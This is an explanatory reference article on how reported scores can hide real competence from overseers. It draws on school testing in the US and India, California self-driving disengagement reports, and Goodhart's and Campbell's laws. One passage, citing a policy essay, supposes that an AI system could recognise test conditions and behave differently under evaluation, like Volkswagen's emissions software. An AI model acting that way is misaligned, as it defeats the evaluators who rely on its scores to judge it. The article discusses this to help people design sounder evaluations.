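# How reported scores can hide real competence from overseers

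## What a reported score tells an overseer and what it leaves out

Many decisions rely on a number because the decision-maker cannot directly see what it represents. An education ministry cannot observe every classroom, so it uses exam results. An environmental regulator reads pollution figures from an auditor, and a company choosing an AI system looks at benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test problems. The number usually carries some information, but it can make the underlying ability look much better or worse than it is, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether this has happened.

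A diner reading the hygiene score in a restaurant's window is an *overseer*, a person who must act on a score without observing the competence directly. The restaurant displays the score, so it is the *reporter*, whoever produces or passes on the score. The diner cares about how safely the kitchen handles food every day of the year, which is the *target competence*. The figure on the card is a *proxy score*, a measured number that people use in place of the target competence. An inspector based it on a checklist completed in one afternoon.

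A restaurant's hygiene score can mislead diners in three ways that all look the same to them but need different remedies. The inspector's checklist may omit some habits that make people ill. The cooks may have cleaned that morning because they knew the inspector was coming. Or the owner may have left last year's better score card in the window.

### Three gaps

The bookkeeping that follows is this reference's own, and textbooks do not use it under these names. Let T be true competence on the whole target, C true competence on the part that the test covers, P the measured score, and R the score that reaches the overseer. Then

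R − T = (R − P) + (P − C) + (C − T)

The identity holds for any numbers because P and C cancel, so it sorts an error by where it arose but provides no evidence about the world. C − T is the *coverage gap*, which exists when people are better or worse at the tested part than at the whole. P − C is the *inflation gap*, the measured score minus true competence on the tested part. R − P is the *reporting gap*, which arises when somebody selects, alters or omits results before they reach the overseer.

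Suppose a ministry wants pupils to master 100 equally important skills, and its test covers 20 of them. At first, pupils have mastered 50 per cent of both the tested and the untested skills, so their score of 50 is accurate. The ministry then sets a pass mark of 70. The school moves teaching time to the 20 tested skills, where mastery rises to 80 per cent, while mastery of the other 80 skills falls to 45 per cent. True competence is now 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 45 = 52 per cent. Teachers also give some help during the test, which raises the measured score to 84. The pupils sit the test several times, averaging 84, and the school reports the best result, 88.

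| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the 20 tested skills (C) | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Mastery of the 80 untested skills | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| True competence on all 100 (T) | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Measured score (P) | 50 | 84 | +34 |
| Reported score (R) | 50 | 88 | +38 |

The ministry sees a gain of 38 points and a comfortable pass, but the true gain is 2 points and the true level is 18 points below the pass mark. Of the 36 points between R and T, the coverage gap accounts for 28, and the reporting and inflation gaps account for 4 each. If an investigator stopped the help and the selective reporting, the score would fall to 80 and the school would still pass. The coverage gap would remain because it comes only from teachers teaching what the test covers, which isn't cheating.

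A reported score can also be too low. If pupils have mastered 75 per cent of everything but score 60 because the questions are badly worded, the inflation gap is −15, and the school fails when it ought to pass. A test-taker who holds back produces the same reading, and sometimes there is an incentive to keep scores low. In American programmes for disadvantaged children in the 1970s, staff were rumoured to give the opening test in a way that lowered scores, so that the closing test would show a bigger gain. An AI system may score low because of weak *elicitation*, the effort testers make during a test to bring out the best a system can do. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel. If a test's narrow coverage adds 15 points and its clumsy wording removes 15, then R = T, but an overseer would be wrong to take that agreement as proof that the test is sound.

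How much a gap matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If every school's score is 36 points too high, the ministry can still rank the schools correctly, but it will misjudge their level and pass nearly all of them. When gaps differ from one reporter to the next, the ranking becomes unreliable too.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the example, trouble started when the ministry attached a pass mark to the test. Two "laws" from the mid-1970s, which people often conflate, predict such trouble.

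Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote that heavier reliance on a social statistic in making decisions has two effects. People have more reason to falsify the statistic, and its use is more likely to damage the activity it was supposed to track. He counted these as two laws, and the two effects can occur separately. The first affects the number, as when the school's score rises from 80 to 88 with no change in what anybody knows, and the second affects the activity being measured, as when the untested skills fall from 50 to 45. On Campbell's view, a score can therefore harm that activity even if the overseer knows the score is misleading.

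He called his evidence mainly anecdotal. Cities judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, and some departments improved the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Prosecutors also offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to burglaries they had not committed. In Texarkana, an experiment paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, which in the terms used here means they denied that there was any T apart from P.

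Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in 1971, when the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience troublesome and at times unhappy. He and his colleagues had found a fairly stable statistical relationship linking the quantity of money to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would mean that interest rates alone could keep money under control. Within about two years, the relationship had broken down for the Bank's preferred measure, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. It held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the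 measure the central bank had chosen.

He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) states it, a pattern that statisticians have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it as a means of control. This claim is narrower than Campbell's. Its subject is a correlation, and nobody has to falsify anything for the correlation to fail. British banks, newly free to compete, offered such good rates on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Statisticians could count those deposits perfectly and still learn less than before about incomes and prices. (That is Goodhart's own explanation. His critics blamed a monetary policy that was simply too loose, so even the founding case is open to dispute.)

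The version most people know, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later than Goodhart's. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the spread of audit in British universities. Her version is easier to remember, but it makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's because it leaves out the word "tend".

Neither Campbell nor Goodhart said how large the distortion would be or how soon it would come. Campbell thought some indicators, including the American census and the cost-of-living index, were relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Much presumably depends on what the reporter gains or loses by the score, which is the starting point for formal models of incentives.

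### An accurate count that does not measure safety

A score can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even when nobody is trying to influence it. Psychologists use the term *construct* for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its results reflect that quality. A bathroom scale may be accurate to the gram and still be a bad measure of fitness. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the link between a number and the quality behind it as an assumption that needs its own evidence, however carefully the number was collected. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "proxy displacement" for cases where evaluators skip gathering that evidence and treat a convenient metric as the quality itself. The cases they chose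 to illustrate this include hospital software for detecting sepsis that did well in internal checks and then missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases.

California's records of self-driving cars show the problem clearly. Under rules dating from 2014, companies that tested these cars on the state's public roads had to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the technology failed and the self-driving mode shut off, or the test driver had to take over for safety. Dividing the count by the miles driven gives a rate that makes it easy to rank companies. Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* reports that in one year Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles over 1.45 million miles, and Cruise had 0.082 over 831,040 miles. That is roughly 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise.

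Even if both companies counted without mistakes, their cars were not necessarily about equally safe, because the rate also depends on where the cars drove and who sat behind the wheel. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer takeovers than one that tests the same car in a city centre. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and its technology chief at the time, said that test drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car would have coped. He also believed that the metric was pushing companies to test in easier places.

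Vogt had an interest in the matter, and so did the other developers whose complaints Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* collects. But one of them was Waymo, which had the lower of the two rates given above. Because that number made Waymo look good, its complaint is somewhat easier to believe than one from a company with an embarrassing rate.

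In the extreme case, the rate can fall because a source of the events it counts has been removed. Cruise once reported no disengagements in 6,400 miles without a safety driver. The blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* points out that an empty car has nobody on board to take over. The only events left to count were a stop order from the remote operations centre or a fault notice from the software, so the zero was good news but not comparable with a count that includes driver takeovers.

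The count also left out most of what a city might want to know. The reports excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also excluded everything a company did under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so robotaxi driving dropped out of the count as companies moved from testing to carrying paying passengers. Permit holders logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which holds a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

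Disengagement reports also did not capture events such as a driverless robotaxi stopping in a traffic lane and blocking a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew of such events only through social media and the news. The DMV dropped disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report stranded vehicles, system failures and total miles for both testing and commercial service, and hard braking for testing.

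The mistake belonged to readers who used the reports to compare companies, and none of this shows that the California DMV published a bad number. The DMV's last annual release on the subject, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), described the reports as a view of each company's activities, "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The DMV came to suspect Cruise of a different kind of failure, withholding evidence. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown the video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. If those claims are right, that was a reporting gap, because Cruise had the evidence and passed on only part of it.

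The three-gap sum does not strictly apply to the takeover counts, because takeovers per thousand miles and safety have no common scale, so we can't subtract one from the other. Sorting the errors still helps, because a perfectly honest reporter could have fixed the omission in the Cruise case but not the league table.

### Why overseers need a second measurement, and how it can mislead them

With only R, an overseer has one equation and three unknown gaps, and so cannot separate them. Another score of the same kind from the same reporter will probably have the same gaps. It helps to have a *second measurement* of the same competence, one that the reporter did not control or prepare for. If the two disagree by more than chance allows, at least one of them is wrong.

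If S is the second result, the overseer can calculate R − S but needs to know R − T, and the two differ by S's own error. In the school example, outsiders might draw a fresh test from all 100 skills. If pupils try their best, the score should come out near 52 and reveal the whole gap of 36 points. If they make less effort because the result does not count for them, they may score 46, and the gap will look like 42. A second measurement can only expose gaps that it does not share with the first. If the outsiders are strict about helpers and allow one sitting, but take their questions from the same 20 skills, the score will be 80. The discrepancy is then only 8 points, and the ministry may conclude that the school exaggerates a little when the real problem is the other 28 points.

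Volkswagen's engineers wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. Regulators could have repeated the official test a hundred times and got the same clean result, because the software would have recognised the test each time. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, see the same risk in AI evaluation, except that an AI system can adapt to test conditions without an engineer programming it to. Their paper is a policy essay, not an experiment, and its examples don't fully support its claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure. They still give sensible advice, which is to use several measures, and several evaluators with different incentives, and to check from time to time whether a measure still tracks what it once did. Any added measure needs the same check, since it may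 become the next target as soon as somebody attaches consequences to it.

Independent evaluators also often lack the records they need. The better way to judge self-driving cars is to compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in similar conditions, and one such study covered 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving with no one at the wheel. That study needed mileage data that the operator had but public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, since the people best placed to measure often have an interest in the result. Serious crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles, so even a fully independent study may be too small to detect one.

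Somebody also has to want the second measurement. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test questions. In a later experiment of the same kind in Seattle, the teachers' union kept watch.

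## American state school tests compared with the national assessment

Each American state sets its own tests and judges schools by the results. Congress also requires the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which a federal statistics agency gives to samples of pupils whether or not anyone doubts the state results. If a state's scores rise because pupils have learned more, NAEP scores should reflect some of the gain.

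The two tests differ in most practical respects. According to the comparison that reardon, Ho and Min (2026) give in *Two Watches*, a state tests 95 to 99 per cent of its pupils every year, in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. NAEP produces state results only for grades 4 and 8, normally every second year, and typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than one child could get through in a sitting. Trained administrators run the session instead of the pupils' own teachers. NAEP gives no scores for individual schools, so a principal has little reason to prepare for it. (For the same reason it can't show which schools have inflated scores. That takes a retest in the schools themselves, as researchers carried out in two Indian states.)

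Pupils may not try on a test with low stakes. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) lists motivation among the reasons two tests can disagree, along with their content, testing conditions and statistical properties. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues argued in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) that any lack of effort on NAEP should be about the same each time. It would then lower scores without distorting the gains from one year to another, which is a good reason to compare trends.

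Because the tests use different scales, researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group past about 10 per cent of the others. Tennessee's third-graders gained roughly that much in reading from being in small classes.

### Kentucky and Texas in the 1990s

Kentucky promised teachers money for higher scores on its state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Schools whose scores fell or kept stalling risked sanctions that could include a state takeover, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, a critical account by a group that campaigns on testing. By December 1997 scores had risen in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, as White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*.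 A report to lawmakers the following month recommended a change that would have delayed the teachers' money by at least two years. Its authors said they would otherwise be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions", according to Education Week (1998).

In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked teachers what explained the first gains in their own schools. The teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit than improved knowledge or skills. Their answer deserves some weight because they had every reason to say the opposite, but it doesn't show how large the inflation was. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron then examined how far the gains were real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*. Klein and colleagues later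 cited that report among the studies that had found inflated scores or unwanted test preparation.

Kentucky's results also gave people a reason to doubt NAEP. The state's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the 1998 sample excluded some pupils with disabilities, and leaving out weak readers raises an average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded children with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The comparison was possible because the state's high-stakes test covered pupils with disabilities better than NAEP did. *The Assessment of Students With Disabilities in Kentucky* (Koretz, 1997) found that the state test included nearly all of them.

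The gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils there had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Klein and colleagues compared the fourth-graders of 1994 with those of 1998 on both TAAS and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In reading, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and pupils of colour gained 0.15, about the same as in the country as a whole. On TAAS the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group.

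The mathematics results were more favourable to Texas. Its fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country, so at least part of the reported improvement was real. The TAAS gains were larger still, although they cover 1994 to 1998, which only partly overlaps the NAEP period. In eighth grade, Texas did only slightly better than the country on NAEP, while its TAAS scores rose sharply.

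The racial gap in scores also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. In 1998, white fourth-graders scored one standard deviation above black fourth-graders in reading on NAEP, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because TAAS was too easy for some pupils, and a child who already gets nearly everything right cannot pull further ahead. But an easy test would also have limited the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

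Klein and colleagues had become suspicious of TAAS because of a smaller study. In 1997 they gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the children had taken TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the other tests, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). Averaging pupils' scores by school normally strengthens such correlations, because individual luck cancels out. The school averages on the three outside tests did correlate strongly with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88, but their correlations with TAAS fell to between −0.07 and 0.21.

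An official who ranked these schools by TAAS would therefore have produced an order almost unrelated to their results on the other tests. One explanation is that some schools prepared much harder for TAAS than others did, which would raise all their pupils' TAAS scores but not their scores on other tests. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to settle this, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them. In so small a group, chance could hide a moderate correlation but is very unlikely to hide one of 0.7.

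Total scores cannot show why two tests diverge, so Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared individual questions on TAAS and NAEP. On NAEP, pupils must write out some answers and can use calculators or rulers for others, but these differences did not explain why TAAS scores improved faster. Differences in the skills tested and in question format did explain it for fourth-graders, but not for eighth-graders.

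Even the fourth-grade answer does not show how much of the divergence was a coverage gap, from teaching skills that only TAAS tested, and how much was an inflation gap, from pupils learning to recognise the test's question types.

### The estimate for 2009 to 2024

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas partly because their programmes were so prominent, so neither is a good guide to the average state. In 2007, Andrew Ho found that state trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. Jacob found the same difference in two-year trends in four states in the 1990s. In the newest estimate, from May 2026, reardon and colleagues used data from all 50 states and Washington DC and found a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations per two years.

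The gap between state and NAEP gains is small over two years, enough to move an average pupil past 2 per cent of the others. Over ten years it would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, as much as the gain from small classes in Tennessee. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Since 2015, leaving out the pandemic, state test scores have risen by an average of 0.041 every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.008.

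reardon and colleagues first had to discard many of the state trends. States often change their tests or pass marks, after which old and new scores can't be compared. Only 64 per cent of the two-year state trends passed this check, and only 17 per cent of those between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests to go with the Common Core curriculum standards. The researchers might have looked harder for a reason to drop a trend if it disagreed with NAEP, so they mixed the suspicious cases with cases where the tests agreed, and reviewed the documents without knowing which was which.

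The model then treats each measured change as a true change plus an error:

measured NAEP change = δ<sub>N</sub> + e<sub>N</sub>

measured state change = δ<sub>T</sub> + e<sub>T</sub>

Here δ<sub>N</sub> is the change that NAEP would show if it tested every pupil perfectly, and δ<sub>T</sub> is the same for the state test. The errors average zero and are independent of each other. The size of the NAEP error is known from the way NAEP draws its sample. When measured changes vary from state to state, some of that variance is real and some is error, so subtracting the error variance leaves the variance of the true changes. The covariance, which shows how far the two changes move together, needs no such correction because independent errors do not move together. The model can then estimate three things:

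- the *bias*, which is the average of δ<sub>T</sub> minus the average of δ<sub>N</sub>
- the *reliability* of each test's trend, which is the share of the measured variance that is real
- the *true correlation*, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two true standard deviations

State trends on NAEP have a reliability of only 0.49 over the whole period and 0.38 since 2015, so in recent years most of the variation between states in measured trends has been noise. Since 2015, true two-year changes have typically differed from the average by about 0.03 standard deviations, while the typical error in measuring one has been 0.046. A state's measured gain of 0.04 may therefore be due to chance. These errors affect the estimate of bias much less, because they largely cancel when the researchers average over hundreds of trends.

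State trends look highly reliable, at 0.99, because nearly every pupil takes the test, but that figure leaves out *linking error*. A state writes new questions each year and needs to know whether they are harder than last year's, so it repeats a few old questions and uses them to line up the two scales. If those few are unusual, everybody's score shifts, and testing more pupils doesn't reduce the error. Reardon and colleagues could not find published estimates of this error in the states' technical reports, so they borrowed a figure from a study of one state test and tried a range of values.

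How closely the tests agree depends heavily on the variance assumed for the linking error. The true correlation since 2015 is 0.61 with no linking error, 0.70 with an error variance of 0.002, and 0.87 with a variance of 0.004. The covariance is the same in every case, but a higher error variance means that less of the movement in state scores is treated as real, so the movement shared with NAEP makes up a larger share of it. Nobody can yet say, therefore, whether the two tests track rather different kinds of progress or nearly the same kind. The bias stays at 0.048 or 0.049 throughout.

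Not all of the bias is inflation. A state writes its test to match what it has asked schools to teach, and schools that teach it well should improve more on that test than on a national one. For this reason, reardon and colleagues report the 0.05 difference without assigning it a cause. The difference also varies over time. There was none on average between 2011 and 2013, and between 2019 and 2022 state tests showed a larger fall than NAEP did.

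### How a biased trend can improve the estimate

Suppose a state reports a two-year gain of 0.14 standard deviations and NAEP has not tested there. Taking the 0.14 at face value would be a mistake, and subtracting the average bias of 0.05 only partly repairs it, because states differ in how far their tests depart from NAEP. The better method, called *shrinkage*, asks how much a state's unusual result has tended to say about NAEP in the past. The formula is

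estimated NAEP change = average NAEP change + k × (reported state change − average state change)

The weight k is the covariance divided by the measured variance of state changes, or about 0.22 since 2015. The state's gain is 0.099 above the average of 0.041, and 0.22 times 0.099 is 0.022. Adding the average NAEP change of −0.008 gives an estimated gain of 0.014, a tenth of what the state reported.

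The table gives the typical error of five ways of estimating a state's true NAEP change since 2015, as reardon and colleagues calculate them.

| Method | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State change as reported | 0.087 |
| State change minus the average bias | 0.072 |
| NAEP change as measured | 0.046 |
| State change after shrinkage | 0.025 |
| State and NAEP changes combined, after shrinkage | 0.022 |

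The state test and NAEP are about equally informative when treated the same way, and using both is somewhat better than using either alone. The state test, though biased, has a smaller error after adjustment than raw NAEP, but much of that improvement comes from shrinkage. True changes since 2015 have varied so little between states that giving every state the average would produce an error of about 0.032, which is already lower than raw NAEP's. Applying shrinkage to NAEP alone would reduce its error to about 0.025, level with the state test.

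Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the average, so a state whose pupils had truly gained 0.10 more than average would, on average, appear to have gained only 0.04 more. A state whose results had suddenly fallen would also look closer to average than it was. The method still needs NAEP, because the bias and the weight both come from past comparisons with it. Since there was no NAEP round in 2025, reardon and colleagues propose using state scores to estimate changes from 2024 to 2025. They tested this by predicting changes in NAEP rounds that were not used to fit the model. The predictions for 2022 to 2024 differed from the measured NAEP changes by about 0.04, which is respectable given the noise in those changes. For 2017 to 2019 the difference was 0.064.

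### Why state scores run ahead

The simplest mechanism is that teachers spend more class time on what the state test covers. Klein and colleagues cite surveys in which Texas teachers reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation, with more in low-scoring schools. If those schools also had more black and Hispanic pupils, this could help explain why the racial gap closed on TAAS but not on NAEP.

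Practice raises scores most when the questions are predictable. Texas published the TAAS questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next, but the new ones closely resembled the old in wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare their teachers and pupils. Not all preparation is bad. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) sort types of preparation by how they are likely to affect whether score gains are meaningful. Teaching more fractions because the test includes them can produce real learning, though probably less if pupils are only taught to spot the one way in which the test always asks about fractions.

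Schools can also raise an average by changing who takes the test. Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities from NAEP in the 1990s while the national share fell, and more of its pupils repeated a year or dropped out. Klein and colleagues warn that these changes may have inflated even the modest NAEP gains in Texas.

Cheating also distorts scores, including cheating meant to help pupils. Schools in New York marked their own pupils' Regents, the state's high school exit exams. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the pass marks, according to the University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016).

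A state can raise its pass rate by lowering the pass mark, without changing any student's score. Texas eighth-graders needed 25 correct answers out of 48 (52 per cent) to pass social studies in 2009 and 21 (44 per cent) in 2010, according to a press report quoted in Cloaking Inequity's *The High-Stakes Testing Playbook* (2013). The blog presents this as a lower standard. It may have been, but a state may also properly lower the mark when the year's questions are harder.

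NAEP helps here because analysts can work out which NAEP score corresponds to each state's pass mark. But if a state's scores are inflating, its pass mark will appear to fall on the NAEP scale even though the state hasn't changed it. Lowered pass marks cannot account for the 0.05 that Reardon and colleagues found, because the researchers excluded trends in which they knew the marks had changed.

### Phelps's objection that security matters more than stakes

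Most of this research attributes score inflation to high stakes. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames lax test security instead. His main evidence is a 1987 survey by John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who was puzzled that pupils in his low-achieving state kept scoring above the national average. Cannell found that elementary pupils in every state did. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average.

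School districts bought these tests from commercial publishers and ran them unsupervised. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same version for years and sometimes mark the papers themselves. But only one of the tests carried official consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Phelps argues that if high stakes caused score inflation, it would be worse where the stakes were higher. In Cannell's data he finds, if anything, the reverse. Inflation was greatest in states where pupils had traditionally done badly.

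This is good evidence that scores can inflate without rewards or penalties set by law. It is weaker evidence that motives don't matter, because Phelps counts a consequence as a stake only if a law or regulation attaches it to a score. A superintendent who could announce above-average results in a press release had something to gain, and Phelps himself says that administrators used the scores to advertise their own performance. If stakes include everything that the people reporting the scores could gain or lose, Cannell's tests had stakes, and lax security made it possible to inflate the scores.

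Phelps makes a stronger case about what the comparisons can prove. Teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, while trained administrators gave NAEP, so the two tests differed in security as well as in stakes. Nonpartisan Education Review similarly criticizes a later comparison of a Texas state test with a commercial one because it did not account for how schools ran the tests. That comparison relied on an earlier content study, which found that the standards common to both tests covered only 61 per cent of the questions.

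Jacob's study provides a partial answer. If teachers had simply been supplying answers, TAAS scores should have risen faster than NAEP scores even on questions that tested the same skills in the same format. In fourth grade, differences in skills and format were enough to explain the divergence, which suggests that it came from what teachers taught. In eighth grade, those differences were not enough, so cheating and lax security remain possible explanations.

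Score gains under high stakes are sometimes real. An article in Education Next reports that Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb found that mathematics scores on NAEP grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability systems. The article also cites Bruce Fuller and colleagues, who found that the gap between state test and NAEP results widened after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required such systems nationwide. Both findings can be true, since a school under pressure may teach more mathematics and also drill for the state test.

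The New York exams come closest to separating teachers' opportunity to raise scores from their motive for doing so. Teachers marked papers in their own schools and could have raised any score, but Dee and his colleagues identified manipulation mostly just below the pass marks, where a point or two decided whether a pupil passed.

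## Official school exams in two Indian states and the independent retests

The American studies compared two different tests, so part of the gap they found may come from differences in what the tests covered. Two economists avoided this problem in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh by retesting pupils on questions they had already answered in an official exam.

The state government launched the exam, called Pratibha Parv or "Festival of Talent", in 2011. Each year, between 6 and 7 million children in grades 1 to 8 take it at about 110,000 government schools. Teachers supervise the exam in their own schools and mark most of the papers. The government then grades pupils and schools from A to E, and those with a D or an E are supposed to get extra help. The scores do not formally affect teachers' pay or promotion, and pupils move up a grade whatever they score.

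According to the official results, schools improved quickly. The average school score rose from 57 out of 100 in 2012 to 69 in 2016, and the share of schools graded D or E fell from 21 per cent to 3 per cent. Progress was much slower in surveys by Pratham, an Indian education charity, where the share of third-graders in government schools who could read a second-grade text rose from 7 per cent to 10 per cent over the same period. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, nevertheless listed the exam as a national best practice in 2016, and the national education policy of 2020 calls for similar tests in every state.

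### The same questions a month later

Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, audited the January 2017 exam. The following month, surveyors hired by the research team visited 283 schools without warning and gave a test that included questions from the official exam. The surveyors supervised the test and the team marked it centrally. The state had told schools that year to record pupils' answers to individual questions, so Singh and Berg could compare the answers recorded for each child in January with those the same child gave in February. They used only multiple-choice questions because the marking of these is not open to dispute.

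In the official records, pupils had answered 64.0 per cent of the mathematics questions and 71.7 per cent of the Hindi questions correctly. In the retest they answered 25.1 and 37.9 per cent correctly, so the official scores were higher by 38.9 and 33.8 points. The official score was much higher on all but one of the 69 questions. Even the retest score in mathematics may overstate what pupils knew, because they could have scored 25 per cent by guessing if each question had four options, as is common.

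Because the questions were the same, the coverage gap cancels out, and only the inflation and reporting gaps remain. A pupil who copies adds to the inflation gap, while a teacher who records a higher mark than the paper earned adds to the reporting gap. The retest cannot separate these two gaps. It also cannot show whether the exam covers the right things, and it left out some of what the exam did cover. Singh (2020), in an earlier working paper also called *Myths of Official Measurement*, notes that the Hindi comparison excludes essays and questions that require recalling textbook facts.

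### Could pupils have forgotten the material or not tried?

The fall of almost 40 points could have causes other than dishonesty. The official exam was scheduled, so pupils could have revised for it and forgotten much of the material within a month. They may also have tried less hard for visiting researchers than for their own teachers.

Singh and Berg test these explanations by comparing grades. In January 2017 the state took extra precautions in grade 8 by using several versions of the question paper, which makes copying harder, and sending the answers to another school for marking. If forgetting or low effort explained the whole discrepancy, it should have been about as large in grade 8 as in the grades below. In mathematics, the discrepancy was 54 points in grade 7 and about 31 in grade 8. In Hindi, it was 36 points in grades 6 and 7 and about 9 in grade 8. The difference between grades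 was the same when Singh and Berg compared classes within the same school.

Individual answers show the same pattern. In grade 7, a pupil whose official record showed a correct answer to a mathematics question was only 4 percentage points more likely to get it right in the retest than a pupil whose record showed a wrong one, so the official answer gave almost no information about whether the child could do the sum. In grade 8, the difference was about 13 points.

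The researchers also watched the exam in 51 classrooms at 17 other schools, over two school years. They saw copying in 50 of the 51, usually by more than half the class. In 20 classrooms the teacher left the room for part of the exam. Some teachers gave hints or helped children replace wrong answers with right ones. The state had assigned an outside official to each school, but the researchers only twice saw one observe the exam in detail. They had chosen the schools by hand, so the figures are not estimates for the whole state. But staff knew they were being watched, which should have made them more careful.

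Together, these findings are convincing evidence that cheating caused much of the discrepancy, but not that it caused all of it. Grade 8 pupils are older and answered different questions, and the mathematics comparison rests on only two grades. The 31-point gap that remained in grade 8 mathematics could be due to cheating that the precautions failed to stop, or partly to forgetting and low effort.

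Another limitation is that only about 53 per cent of pupils were at school on the day of the retest, whereas nearly all were present for the official exam. That is close to normal attendance in the state, and pupils couldn't have stayed away to avoid the retest because nobody had announced it. Those who took it had slightly better official scores than the rest. Singh and Berg therefore think their estimate is a little too low, because the discrepancy was larger among weaker pupils. In Hindi it was just above 40 points for the weakest tenth of pupils and under 15 for the strongest, partly because a child who already gets most answers right has less room for inflation. Their reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the pattern among children who attended also holds for those who were not retested.

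### Inflation without formal stakes

In Kentucky and Texas, rules put teachers' money or standing at stake. Teachers in Madhya Pradesh faced no such rule, but score inflation there was still very large. One teacher told the researchers that if he gave honest C grades instead of As, there would be "someone here from the administration with a stick asking why". He said each level of the administration passed the good results upwards and took credit for them.

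Ideas for India, a website on economic policy, similarly suggests that once officials add up pupils' scores by school, block and district, the people in charge at each level care how the totals look. Honest marking also takes work. A teacher who reports low scores may have to explain them, while a teacher who reports inflated ones faces no penalty, so even a weak motive may be enough to inflate scores. This fits Phelps's observation that scores can inflate where no law attaches consequences to them.

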